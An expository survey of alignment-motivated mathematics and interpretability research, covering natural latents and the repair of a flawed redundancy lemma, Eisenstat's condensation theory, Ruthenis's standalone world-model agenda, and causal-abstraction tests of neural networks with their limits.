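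Suppose a channel carries a million random bits. If it works, the output is a perfect copy of the input. If it is broken, the output is a million unrelated random bits. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working.

For Alice, the message is a natural latent, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the input and output are almost independent, so an empty latent is natural to about the same precision. These two latents differ by a million bits, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's forecasts is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change one view into the other. If Bob compared the first hundred bits of the input and output and found that they all matched, he would adopt Alice's view.

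So agents with similar forecasts don't always have similar natural latents, at least when we measure similarity by this divergence. However, fifty bits is small only compared with a million. The construction needs a large divergence to make both latents precise, so it doesn't show what happens when two models differ by a small fraction of a bit.

Readers disagreed about whether the result is a defect. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole subject. Another suggested that a sensible agent would treat the working and broken channels as separate hypotheses and find a natural latent for each, instead of looking for one that covers the mixture.

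Wentworth and Lorell considered a different fix: resample each observable once, in the same way as in the earlier definition of redundant information, and use the new values as the latent. For Bob, this latent is nearly always random noise, but it has a tiny chance of containing the real message. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any particular value of the latent would imply about the channel. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound for this construction, which they called mediocre and which gets worse as the number of variables grows.

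*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a post from August 2024, gives a partial answer for weighted averages of several models. If a latent stays natural as the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model. For example, suppose several models predict share prices, and one of them produces random numbers. A latent for "market conditions" may look natural under the usual weights, but it won't stay natural if the weight on that model increases greatly. Someone interpreting an ensemble of networks could run the same check. However, one author acknowledged in the discussion of *Natural Latents* that the main theorem still isn't robust when the agents only approximately agree.

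### From noisy latents to definite ones

Wentworth and Lorell originally used the more lenient form of redundancy, in which the second observable adds little information about the latent once we have seen the first. They call a latent "stochastic" if it meets this condition and "deterministic" if each observable nearly determines it. A stochastic latent, however, can contain irrelevant noise. If Alice attaches a random number to her latent, the lenient condition still holds because neither log contains any information about the number. But Bob can't work out the number, so translation is no longer guaranteed.

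A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave a more everyday example. Whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples both depend on the temperature. You can't tell the exact temperature from either observation, but if both change at the same threshold, you can tell from either one which side of it the temperature is on. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, and the side of the threshold is a deterministic one.

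Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because an analyst can search for three variables, each of which screens off the other two from one another. But deterministic latents are the ones that translate between models. It would therefore be useful to know that any system with an approximate stochastic latent also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to show in the exact case, because the name of the block can always serve as the deterministic latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case in which the error grows by a factor of two or three, or not much more.

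Four months later they announced their own proof, which depended on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma concerns replacing a latent that satisfies both redundancy conditions to within ε with a new value drawn from its probabilities given X₂ alone. X₁ then adds nothing about the new latent once we know X₂. According to the lemma, the other redundancy error would be at most 9ε. Starting from such a latent, they considered improvements that reduced some errors without increasing any others. When no such improvement was possible, latent values that could occur together gave identical predictions about one observable. Merging those values left a deterministic latent.

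In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the lemma. The proof replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a simpler squared distance, whose geometry gave the factor of nine. This replacement is accurate only when the two distributions give nearly the same probability to each outcome, in relative terms. The proof tried to meet this condition by diluting the latent, replacing its value with a blank most of the time, which makes all the errors small but doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities. If the probabilities of some outcome were 0.002 and 0.001, diluting them a thousandfold would give 0.000002 and 0.000001, and one would still be twice the other.

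Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and they soon found a family of counterexamples in which it grew without limit, so no larger constant could make the lemma true. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar exceptions in their own numerical tests and had attributed them to rounding error. The theorems in *Natural Latents* still hold because they assume deterministic redundancy from the start, but Wentworth and Lorell can no longer claim that this assumption loses no generality.

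Attempts at repair began immediately. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used that divergence to measure the difference between distributions instead. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, from January 2026, notes that a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ are always available as latents. A constant works well when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy works well when they nearly determine each other. The best of the three has errors no greater than the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). In numerical searches, Gillen and Harwood found no case where the best deterministic latent was much more than twice as bad as the best stochastic one.

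### A constant of 1,771

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that he had produced in about a month of work with large language models. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function of them has errors that satisfy

total deterministic error ≤ C × total stochastic error of any latent.

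Each total adds the mediation error to the two redundancy errors, and the proof gives C = 1,771.

A computer-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, and language models sometimes add assumptions that make their task easier. Here, another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean independently. He connected Lorell's proof to his version and confirmed that it passed a stricter checker. The result is therefore fairly secure, but Lorell declined to write out the argument in prose, so people have so far learned little from it about why the theorem is true.

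Within weeks, contributors using language models reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Lorell had suspected from numerical tests that the true value was about 1.84, but another contributor found that it must be at least 1.948. The best constant therefore lies between about 1.95 and 96. The same contributor obtained machine-checked bounds for more than two observables, and these bounds depend on the number of observables.

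The size of the constant matters a lot in practice. With nine readings on each side, the valve's state has a total stochastic error of about 0.009 bits. Multiplying by 1,771 gives a bound of 16 bits, which is useless because a variable that never changes has a total error of only 0.99 bits. Multiplying by 96 gives about 0.88 bits, which is only slightly better than the unchanging variable. If the true constant is near 2, the bound would be about 0.02 bits, which would be useful. We don't need the theorem in this example, because we already know that each batch nearly determines the valve's state. But an analyst studying a trained network may have only the stochastic latent, and its total error would have to be about a hundred times smaller than an unchanging variable's for a constant of 96 to give a useful bound.

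The theorem becomes false if the deterministic latent must explain the relationship at least as well as the stochastic one, with only the redundancy error allowed to grow. For example, suppose a latent for the valve's two single readings reveals A one time in 100 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.317 bits and its total redundancy error is only 0.0068 bits. A constant doesn't qualify as the deterministic latent, because its mediation error is slightly higher, at 0.320 bits. Every other function of the two readings has a total redundancy error of at least 0.680 bits, a hundred times that of the stochastic latent. If the stochastic latent revealed A one time in 1,000, the ratio would be a thousand.

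The exact limit on mediation error causes the problem. A designer who tolerates another 0.003 bits of mediation error can use the constant and has no redundancy error. The proved theorem avoids the problem by adding the errors together, so a large drop in redundancy error can offset a small rise in mediation error. Lorell would still like a constructive proof, since the present one shows that a suitable variable exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

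## How can many such variables be organised into one readable model?

A natural latent is a single variable, but an operator usually needs several, and different ones for different questions. Suppose a plant has two production lines with two gauges on each. Every gauge shows whether the plant's power is high or low, whether the valve on its line is open or shut, and whether the gauge needs cleaning. That makes seven yes-or-no facts: one about power, two about valves and four about cleaning. Suppose they are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no.

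The four gauges have no natural latent. Power is the only fact we can read from every gauge, but once we know it, two gauges on the same line still share a bit of information about their valve. Adding both valves to the latent would restore mediation, but we can't read both from any single gauge. A sensible display would show the power setting to everyone and each valve to the people who work on its line. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation* explains mathematically why this arrangement is better than others.

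### One variable for each group of observations

Eisenstat allows one latent variable for every group of observations, though most of these latents are usually empty. A latent "contributes" to the observations in its group, and it must be possible to reconstruct each observation from the latents that contribute to it. In the plant, power contributes to all four gauges, each valve to two and each cleaning fact to one.

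Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, compares this to an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, the equations can go in a third notebook tagged with both subjects, so that the clerk fetches them only once for a visitor who asks about both.

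Let Y_A be the latent for group A. The "conditioned score" for a question about a set of observations B is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents for larger groups containing A),

where the sum covers every group A that shares at least one observation with B. The conditioning reflects the fact that the clerk has already fetched the more general notebooks and can use them to read the specific ones. The score can never be less than H(X_B), the entropy of the observations in question. The table compares three ways of storing the gauges' information, in bits.

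| Question | Least possible | Four separate readings | One record of everything | Sorted into seven facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Both gauges on line 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| One gauge from each line | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| All four gauges | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Ordinary compression measures only the last row, where the single record and the seven sorted facts are equally good. The sorted facts are better on the other rows because the user can answer a small question without reading everything.

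### Why two good arrangements must agree

A condensation is perfect if its score is the least possible for every question. Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions. Each latent must be recoverable from any single observation to which it contributes. The latents must also form a Bayesian network in which each latent's parents are the latents for larger groups that contain its own group.

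He also proves that any two perfect condensations of the same observations agree in the following sense. For any group, the latent for that group and the latents for all larger groups containing it, taken together in one condensation, determine the corresponding collection in the other.

This follows from the theorem that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the gauges. Alice can work out her variables for power and line 1 from either gauge on that line. Bob's variables for power and line 1 contain everything that connects those two gauges in his model, so his variables mediate between the gauges. Bob's variables therefore determine Alice's, and by the same argument Alice's determine Bob's. For larger groups, we can repeat the argument one observation at a time.

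The individual latents can still differ, however. Bob could record whether valve 1's position matches the power setting (open with high, shut with low) rather than whether the valve is open. Anyone who also knows the power can recover the valve's position, so Bob's arrangement still scores perfectly. But his variable alone gives no information about whether the valve is open, and most operators would rather have Alice's display.

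When the scores are only close to perfect, some information may end up in a neighbouring latent. Eisenstat's more general theorem allows for this by using a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents to recover Alice's. The closer the scores and the network structure are to perfect, the less uncertainty can remain.

### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked through a less tidy example in March 2026. The data are 36 points on a plane that always form four clusters in two groups. The centres of the clusters within a group are fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

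An autoregressive model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model predicts each word. It generates the full set with the minimum number of bits. But a user who asks only about the last point has to read the information that produced all the others, so the model scores very poorly on that question.

Another kind of generator, common for images, turns one random vector into all 36 points at once. Every part of the vector may affect every point, so answering any question requires the whole vector. This generator scores well only on questions about the full set of points.

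Gillen and Chiang's third model has separate variables for the common shape, the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the position of each point within its cluster. A question about one point now involves only one variable of each kind. The scores are much closer to the minimum for most questions. They still exceed it because one point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre. The excess equals the uncertainty about the relevant latents that remains after seeing the points in question.

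The valve from earlier sections shows how large this excess can be. With one reading on each side, a condensation that uses the valve's state needs 1 + 0.469 bits for a single reading, although the reading has only one bit of entropy. For both readings it needs 1.938 bits, when the minimum is 1.680. Storing the readings separately takes 1 bit for one reading and 2 bits for both. Using the valve's state therefore saves only 0.062 bits when both readings are needed, and uses 0.469 bits more when only one is.

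If each observation is instead a batch of nine readings, a model that shows the valve's state wastes only 0.0046 bits on a question about one batch, while one that stores the batches separately wastes about 0.99 bits on a question about both. Showing the valve's state therefore gets a clearly better score. So condensation, like the theory of natural latents, clearly identifies a variable only when each observation is informative enough to reveal it.

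### From condensations to natural latents and back

Gillen and Chiang also proved results that connect the two theories. They start with an approximate condensation and, for any subset of the observations, collect every latent that contributes to more than one observation in the subset. This collection approximately mediates between those observations, and it can be approximately recovered when any one of them is missing, which they call weak redundancy. In the plant, power and both valves form such a collection for the four gauges, because all three can be recovered from any three gauges.

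Ordinary redundancy requires each observation to be enough on its own. Gillen and Chiang show that this holds approximately when almost everything that any members of the subset share is shared by all of them. The two gauges on line 1 meet this condition, and their natural latent is power together with valve 1. One condensation can therefore supply many natural latents, each for a different part of the system.

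Conversely, a natural latent for a set of observations always gives a simple condensation. We let the natural latent contribute to every observation and store each observation in a separate latent of its own. The excess score comes from the mediation and redundancy errors, so it is small when those errors are small. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem, in which nothing lies above the shared latent.

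### What the score leaves out

Some data have no good condensation, such as the earlier pair of coin tosses together with the record of whether they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no pair has shared information to put in a latent. Storing the variables separately takes three bits, but together they have only two bits of entropy. Condensation has no good way to store synergistic information, which exists only in a combination of variables.

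Demski raises a more general doubt about the rules for fetching notebooks. The theory favours shared concepts only because visitors can ask several questions at once. If each visitor asked one question and the clerk could fetch just the relevant notebook, the best arrangement would be a separate compressed answer to every question, with no shared concepts. He suggests also penalising storage, since repeating the differential equations in every notebook takes up space. That would be a different theory, and nobody has yet shown that it has an agreement theorem. The present score also leaves out the effort of working out an answer from the notebooks, which matters a lot to a human reader.

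In 2026 Demski wrote that he hopes condensation captures "local relevance", meaning that a small part of a representation is enough to answer a typical question. For example, a minus sign is enough to show that a number is negative, whereas judging the mood of a party requires many cues. Efficient compression can destroy this property. If sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally common, each day's weather contains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. A binary file can approach 1.585 bits per day only by encoding several days together, so no part of the file corresponds to a single day.

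The same difficulty affects versions of condensation that use programs and strings instead of entropies. Gillen's notes, *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, describe a main program that can look up a list of other strings. To score a question, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still produces the right answer, then add up the lengths of what remains. For an image of two red squares on black, Gillen expects a string for the idea of a red square and another for each particular square. A question about a whole square should score well, but a question about one pixel should score badly because it needs the same strings.

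The method fails on a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the digits are ones. Each digit has about 0.881 bits of entropy, so 1,000 digits could be encoded in about 881 bits. But a separate string for each digit takes at least one bit, or 1,000 bits for the sequence, and a string recording the 70 per cent only adds to the length. The program must either leave the 70 per cent unused or encode the digits in batches, in which case answering a question about one digit takes more bits. Gillen describes a possible remedy from Eisenstat. The main program assigns probabilities to the other strings, and each string's length is counted as the negative logarithm of its probability, which can be a fraction of a bit.

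### When one observation isn't enough

Perfect condensation requires every latent to be recoverable from a single observation, which is rarely realistic. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a weaker condition, "almost perfect condensation", which requires each latent to be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the observations in its group. For example, suppose a bag contains dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but many sums involving the same die can reveal its bias.

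The kind of agreement then depends on how much the groups overlap. Eisenstat calls a condensation "well-separated" if, roughly, the groups of different latents differ by many observations. The latents of two well-separated condensations should correspond one to one. Without that condition, each latent in one condensation is determined by a small set of latents in the other. He says such theorems can be proved, but he has not yet settled on the best definition or published the proofs.

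Two summaries of a system can contain similar information even when their variables don't correspond one to one. Suppose a random walker takes one step up or down every minute. One analyst summarises the walk by recording the walker's position at minute 500, and another by recording it at minutes 490 and 510. The average of the second analyst's two positions estimates the first analyst's with a typical error of about 2.2 steps, which is small because the position at minute 500 typically varies by about 22. Neither of the second analyst's variables is equivalent to the first analyst's, so someone comparing two interfaces may need a formula that combines several variables.

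Eisenstat's condition has trouble with structures of similar size. A picture of a tree might have one latent for the overall shape and another for each branch. If the branches are small, we can recover the overall shape without seeing any particular branch. But a large branch is both a separate part and important evidence about the whole, so the requirement that keeps the latents separate conflicts with the one that makes them recoverable. He suggests many physical systems with structure at every scale will have the same problem.

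### Scoring the features of a network

Eisenstat's theory describes a good condensation but doesn't explain how to find one. The LessWrong post *elementary condensation* reports an attempt to calculate the score for variables taken from trained networks. In its first test, each example consisted of three words from one topic, either animals (cat or dog) or tools (hammer or saw). A small language model trained on this data learned the topic, and a weighted sum of the model's internal activity recovered the topic perfectly.

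The analyst still has to decide which words the topic describes. Correlation gives the right answer, since the topic is correlated with all three words. Removing the topic from the model and checking which predictions get worse identifies only the second and third words, because the model predicts the first word before it has any evidence of the topic. If the analyst assigns the topic to those two words alone, a question about the first and second words takes four bits instead of three, because the topic has to be stored again with the first word. An interface should therefore label each variable with what it describes as well as what it means.

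The next experiments compared two ways of extracting variables, with random directions as a control. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the network's activity varies most. The test turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable, used correlation to decide which words the feature described, and compared the condensation score with the score for storing each word separately.

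The results depended on the kind of concept in the data:

- On artificial data with seven overlapping yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the improvement possible with the true concepts. PCA and the random directions did much worse.
- On the opening words of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again came first, though by less. Its best feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".
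- When GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to remember which of 50 words had appeared earlier, PCA won clearly.

Entropy can explain the last result. The sparse autoencoder's features each identified a single word, such as "gym" or "pen". A variable that is "yes" for one word in 50 has only 0.14 bits of entropy. PCA's features each covered about a fifth of the words, which gives 0.72 bits. With only four features available, broad divisions contained more information about which word it was. They would also be harder to name, but the condensation score includes no penalty for that.

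These experiments show that the score can distinguish between methods for choosing variables. The exact scores changed with the settings, but the ranking stayed the same. The experiments did not test the agreement theorem. The post suggests doing so by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best-scoring concepts match.

### A model of the world without an agent

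Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes applying the same idea to a whole world-model, built as a hierarchy in a symbolic language and separate from any agent with its own goals. Reading the model should be like studying a huge computer program and a new physics textbook together, which is hard but doesn't require solving philosophical problems first.

Ruthenis targets the world-model because he doubts that researchers will learn to align a powerful agent in time. An inert model could supply knowledge that helps people solve the problem, such as methods for interpreting neural networks or enhancing adult intelligence. He thinks it should be possible to separate such a model from an agent's goals, but lists the difficulty of doing so among the reasons he might abandon the plan.

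Ruthenis bases his argument that a readable world-model exists on how people think. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies by dividing them into parts and understanding each in turn. He infers that the world can be described in "locally simple" steps, each of which a person can follow after learning the previous ones.

He then argues that compression would find this description. The shortest lossless account of the world would state each shared fact once, at the highest level where it applies. If we measure length in a language people can read, such as Python, the shortest account might still use an unfamiliar language, but it would have to include a definition of that language in Python. The shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps rather than a large neural network, because every parameter of the network would add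 to the length.

Demski's discussion of condensation offers a strong reply to this argument, which is that the shortest program that produces some data can be incomprehensible because brevity is the only criterion. In the example with equally common types of weather, the most compact file mixes several days together. Ruthenis expects some obscure shortcuts and hopes that practical adjustments can deal with them. Condensation addresses the problem more directly by also requiring good answers to small questions, so it seems a better objective than total length.

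### Learning the hierarchy

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is to learn a hierarchy from a fixed set of variables. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes finding the information common to every member of each group, removing from each group's variable anything that a larger group already shares, and deleting the variables left empty. For the gauges, this procedure would give the seven facts in the table.

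The resulting variables may not mean much on their own. In a toy shop's catalogue, the variable for "toy" contains only what must be added to "product" to get a toy. Ruthenis calls these variables "abstraction factors" and gets a recognisable object by combining each with the factors above it. Bob's record of whether the valve "matches" the power has the same problem. An interface could solve it by always showing a variable together with those above it.

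Ruthenis handles synergistic information by adding a new variable for each group, which contains what the members reveal only in combination. For two coin tosses, the new variable records whether they match. The hierarchy then needs three bits to describe two bits of data, so it is no longer the shortest description. He suggests that the extra bit may belong to the description of the model itself, but says the idea is recent and may be confused.

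A reader proposed ignoring synergistic information, as condensation does, and accepting approximate results. Ruthenis replied that synergistic information is too important a feature of the world to ignore. For instance, no single atom is enough to identify a dog, but a skull or a strand of DNA is. Another reader suggested looking for information shared between groups of atoms instead of individual ones. "Dog" would then be the information shared by the skull, the DNA and the bark. Ruthenis thought this definition seemed more correct than his own.

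The algorithm is also far too slow to use as written. For four gauges, adding the synergistic variables gives 15 variables and 32,767 groups to check. The 36 points would give about 69 billion variables before the search for shared information began. Ruthenis acknowledges that a practical version would need a way to guess which groups are worth trying, and that researchers still have to agree on definitions of shared and synergistic information.

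### Structures that move

The second problem is that the same variables don't always represent the same object. A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern that travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells contains it. Similarly, the same cells in a person's eye respond to different objects as the person looks around. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm handles moving boundaries by relabelling the elements at each moment. Ruthenis wants a more general ability to search for transformations of the data that reveal a familiar object, and describes his solution as conceptual rather than formal.

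The third problem follows from the first two. The system needs many examples with the relevant variables lined up to learn what a dog is, but it can't line them up without already knowing what a dog is. Ruthenis therefore needs a way to assemble useful examples before the system has learned the concepts in them. He has some preliminary ideas but no full method, and he compares the missing skill to a scientist's sense of which features of a new field deserve attention.

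One critic argued that this sense depends on having goals, because there are endless facts about the wrinkles in shirts and only an agent that wants something has a reason to ignore most of them. Ruthenis answered that people can choose the training data and can use the finished model to construct whatever specific concept they need, just as anyone can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea. The reply is reasonable, but it means that even with a complete world-model, the human operator would still have to decide what matters and name a target.

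Another critic, who works on program induction (the automatic discovery of programs that explain data), said that the plan would require a revolution in that field. Researchers in the field have combined neural networks with hierarchical representations for years, and the critic asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm. Ruthenis replied that tools from another field often make problems much easier, as happened with fast travel once engineers stopped trying to breed faster horses. He offered to explain his specific advantages privately. His public reply does not answer the objection, because the agenda contains no demonstration on real data.

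A third critic questioned whether the model can be kept separate from agents. Much of the world consists of agents and their effects, the critic pointed out, so an accurate model has to represent them, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a dangerous agent might itself be dangerous. Ruthenis proposed training only on biology or physics, and modelling people abstractly where they can't be left out. The critic doubted that anyone could remove the influence of agents from the data without making the model unreliable. Even if Ruthenis succeeds, someone could connect the finished model to a system that learns to pursue goals. He accepts this risk and plans to share the most powerful algorithms only with people he trusts to keep them secret.

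## Is prediction enough, or must the variables also support interventions?

All the criteria so far concern what variables reveal about one another. None of them covers what happens when somebody changes one.

Suppose that air pressure is low on one day in five. A storm follows 70 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of the others, and a barometer reads the pressure correctly nine times in ten. If pressure is not among the candidate variables, the barometer reading belongs to the storm's Markov blanket. The reading helps predict storms, which follow 18 per cent of all days but 50 per cent of days with a low reading, so P(storm | reading = low) = 0.5. But if someone pushes the needle to "low" on a randomly chosen day, the chance of a storm is still 18 per cent, which Pearl's notation expresses as P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.18.

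Adding the pressure to the model solves the problem in this case. The pressure screens off the storm from the reading, so the reading is no longer part of the blanket. But a designer rarely knows whether the records include every such common cause.

Screening off is enough for prediction only while the system keeps producing its variables in the usual way. Near sea level, for example, carrying a barometer 100 metres uphill lowers its reading by about 12 hectopascals, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of coming bad weather. The reading has changed for a reason that was absent from the original data, so forecasts based on that data no longer apply.

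Whether a variable is useful for interventions also depends on what the user wants to control. If a network forecasts storms from the barometer reading, changing the reading changes the forecast but not the weather.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, disconnects it from its usual causes, and leaves the rules for the other variables unchanged. A soft intervention gives the variable a new rule instead, as when an engineer makes a constant-speed pump respond to the level in a tank.

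A further difficulty is that there may be several ways to set a summary. The tank's operator can raise the net inflow by opening the inlet or by closing the outlet. Both have the same effect on the water level at midnight, so net inflow works as a control for the operator. But they have different effects on the month's output, so net inflow doesn't work as a control for the accountant. A summary supports interventions aimed at a target only if every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on that target.

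### When a small causal model matches a large one

Causal abstraction extends this requirement to a whole model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory for deterministic systems such as neural networks. The theory relates a detailed model L, such as a network with all its neurons, to a simpler model H, such as an algorithm that a person can read. An alignment assigns each variable in H a group of variables in L and a function that calculates the H variable's value from that group. The groups don't overlap, and the analyst may ignore some of L's variables.

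H is a causal abstraction of L if we get the same result whether we intervene on L and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on H. In symbols,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where i is an intervention, τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and Solve gives the resulting values of all a model's variables.

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values of the same variable. They illustrate the third with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Someone who says the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Red" is the better variable for explaining the bird's behaviour, and it is also the smallest summary that predicts whether the bird will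 peck.

The best summary for prediction isn't always the best for intervention, however. Another example from Geiger and colleagues is a network that finds the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative. A second does the same for x₂ − x₁, and a third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three units, so the inputs 10 and 5 give (5 + 0 + 15)/2 = 10. Geiger and colleagues reduce the first two units to a single yes-or-no variable that records whether x₁ is larger, and the simple model uses this variable to choose which number to output.

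The simple model gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. But if we enter 3 and 4 and set the network's first two units to 5 and 0, their values for the inputs 10 and 5, the simple model's variable becomes "yes" and the model outputs 3, while the network outputs (5 + 0 + 7)/2 = 6. Geiger and colleagues present the simple model as an abstraction, but it fails their condition here because its yes-or-no variable omits the size of the difference, which the network uses.

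### Swapping a partial sum

Setting a hidden unit to an arbitrary number may put a network into a state that no input produces, which makes the number's meaning unclear. Interchange interventions, the method of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), avoid this problem by giving the unit the value it takes when the same network runs on another input. The Stanford AI Lab explains the method using a network that adds three numbers.

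Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result in a particular hidden unit, and then adds z. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the hidden unit's value.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the hidden unit's value with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the hypothesis. The partial sum should now be 4 + 5 = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

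Here are three small networks that all add correctly. In each case, we swap the first hidden unit.

| First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | z | Sum of both units | 12 |
| x + y | x + y + z | Second unit only | 6 |
| x | y + z | Sum of both units | 9 |

Only the network in the top row passes. In the middle row, the first unit contains x + y. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activity, would recover this sum perfectly, and an observer could use the unit to predict the output. But nothing in the network uses the unit, so changing it would not change the output, just as changing the barometer's reading would not change the weather.

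Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. Some swaps succeed by chance. If the inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, the hypothesis scores about 7 per cent on the middle network, because the base and source sometimes have the same value of x + y, and 10 per cent on the bottom network, because they sometimes have the same y.

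Researchers can check every swap if the network is small enough. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network agreed with a simple algorithm that compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two answers.

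### Three numbers in a trained network

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied the addition task in GPT-2 small, after training it further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. A trained network may spread a partial sum across many neurons, so they used distributed alignment search. This method rotates the network's activity, swaps the values along only some of the rotated directions, and adjusts the rotation so that the outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible.

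Pîslar and colleagues could locate x, y and z separately up to layer 4 of 12, and by layer 11 only the complete sum x + y + z remained. In the layers between, no partial sum matched perfectly. x + y came closest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at y it can use x but not z. They concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, even within one layer.

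The hypothesis that a single variable holds x + y + z was perfectly accurate at every layer. This accuracy implies only that the chosen directions carry everything the output depends on, so it doesn't show how the network does the addition.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined the hypotheses into one model that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs, and none for inputs it can't explain. Requiring higher accuracy leaves fewer inputs explained. On the addition task and a logic task, the combined models explained more inputs than the separate hypotheses at every level of accuracy. This suggests that an interface should show a variable only for inputs where it is reliable.

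### When almost any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search has to find a map from a network's activity to the variables in the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues don't require this map to be linear, because they fear that the restriction would rule out meaningful structure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction the test is nearly empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

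- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that take their values from other inputs. Roughly, this is because each layer preserves the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of any step of the algorithm. Swapping these values can create combinations that no real input produces. The map can send each of these combinations to a network state with the output the algorithm requires, so the apparent match depends mostly on the map.

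Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily researchers could find such maps. They trained a small three-layer network on a version of the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, the accuracy of the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. With a more complex map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

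The same problem appeared in four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a complex map aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four before they were trained.

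The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, whereas a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to the complex map's only at the end.

The theorem doesn't mean that researchers can find a suitable map for every algorithm in practice. One unlikely algorithm for the matching-pairs task, which copies the first shape into an intermediate variable, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they tried. In the language task, the complex maps also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

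### What restores the content

One safeguard against this last failure is to test a map on new kinds of input as well as new examples. Researchers can also measure how complex a map has to be, or check whether it succeeds equally well on an untrained network. If they have good reason to think a network encodes a variable linearly, they can allow only linear maps. However, there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those.

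Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had a similar argument about probes. A simple probe may miss information and a complex one may learn the task itself, and researchers never agreed on how to choose between them. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

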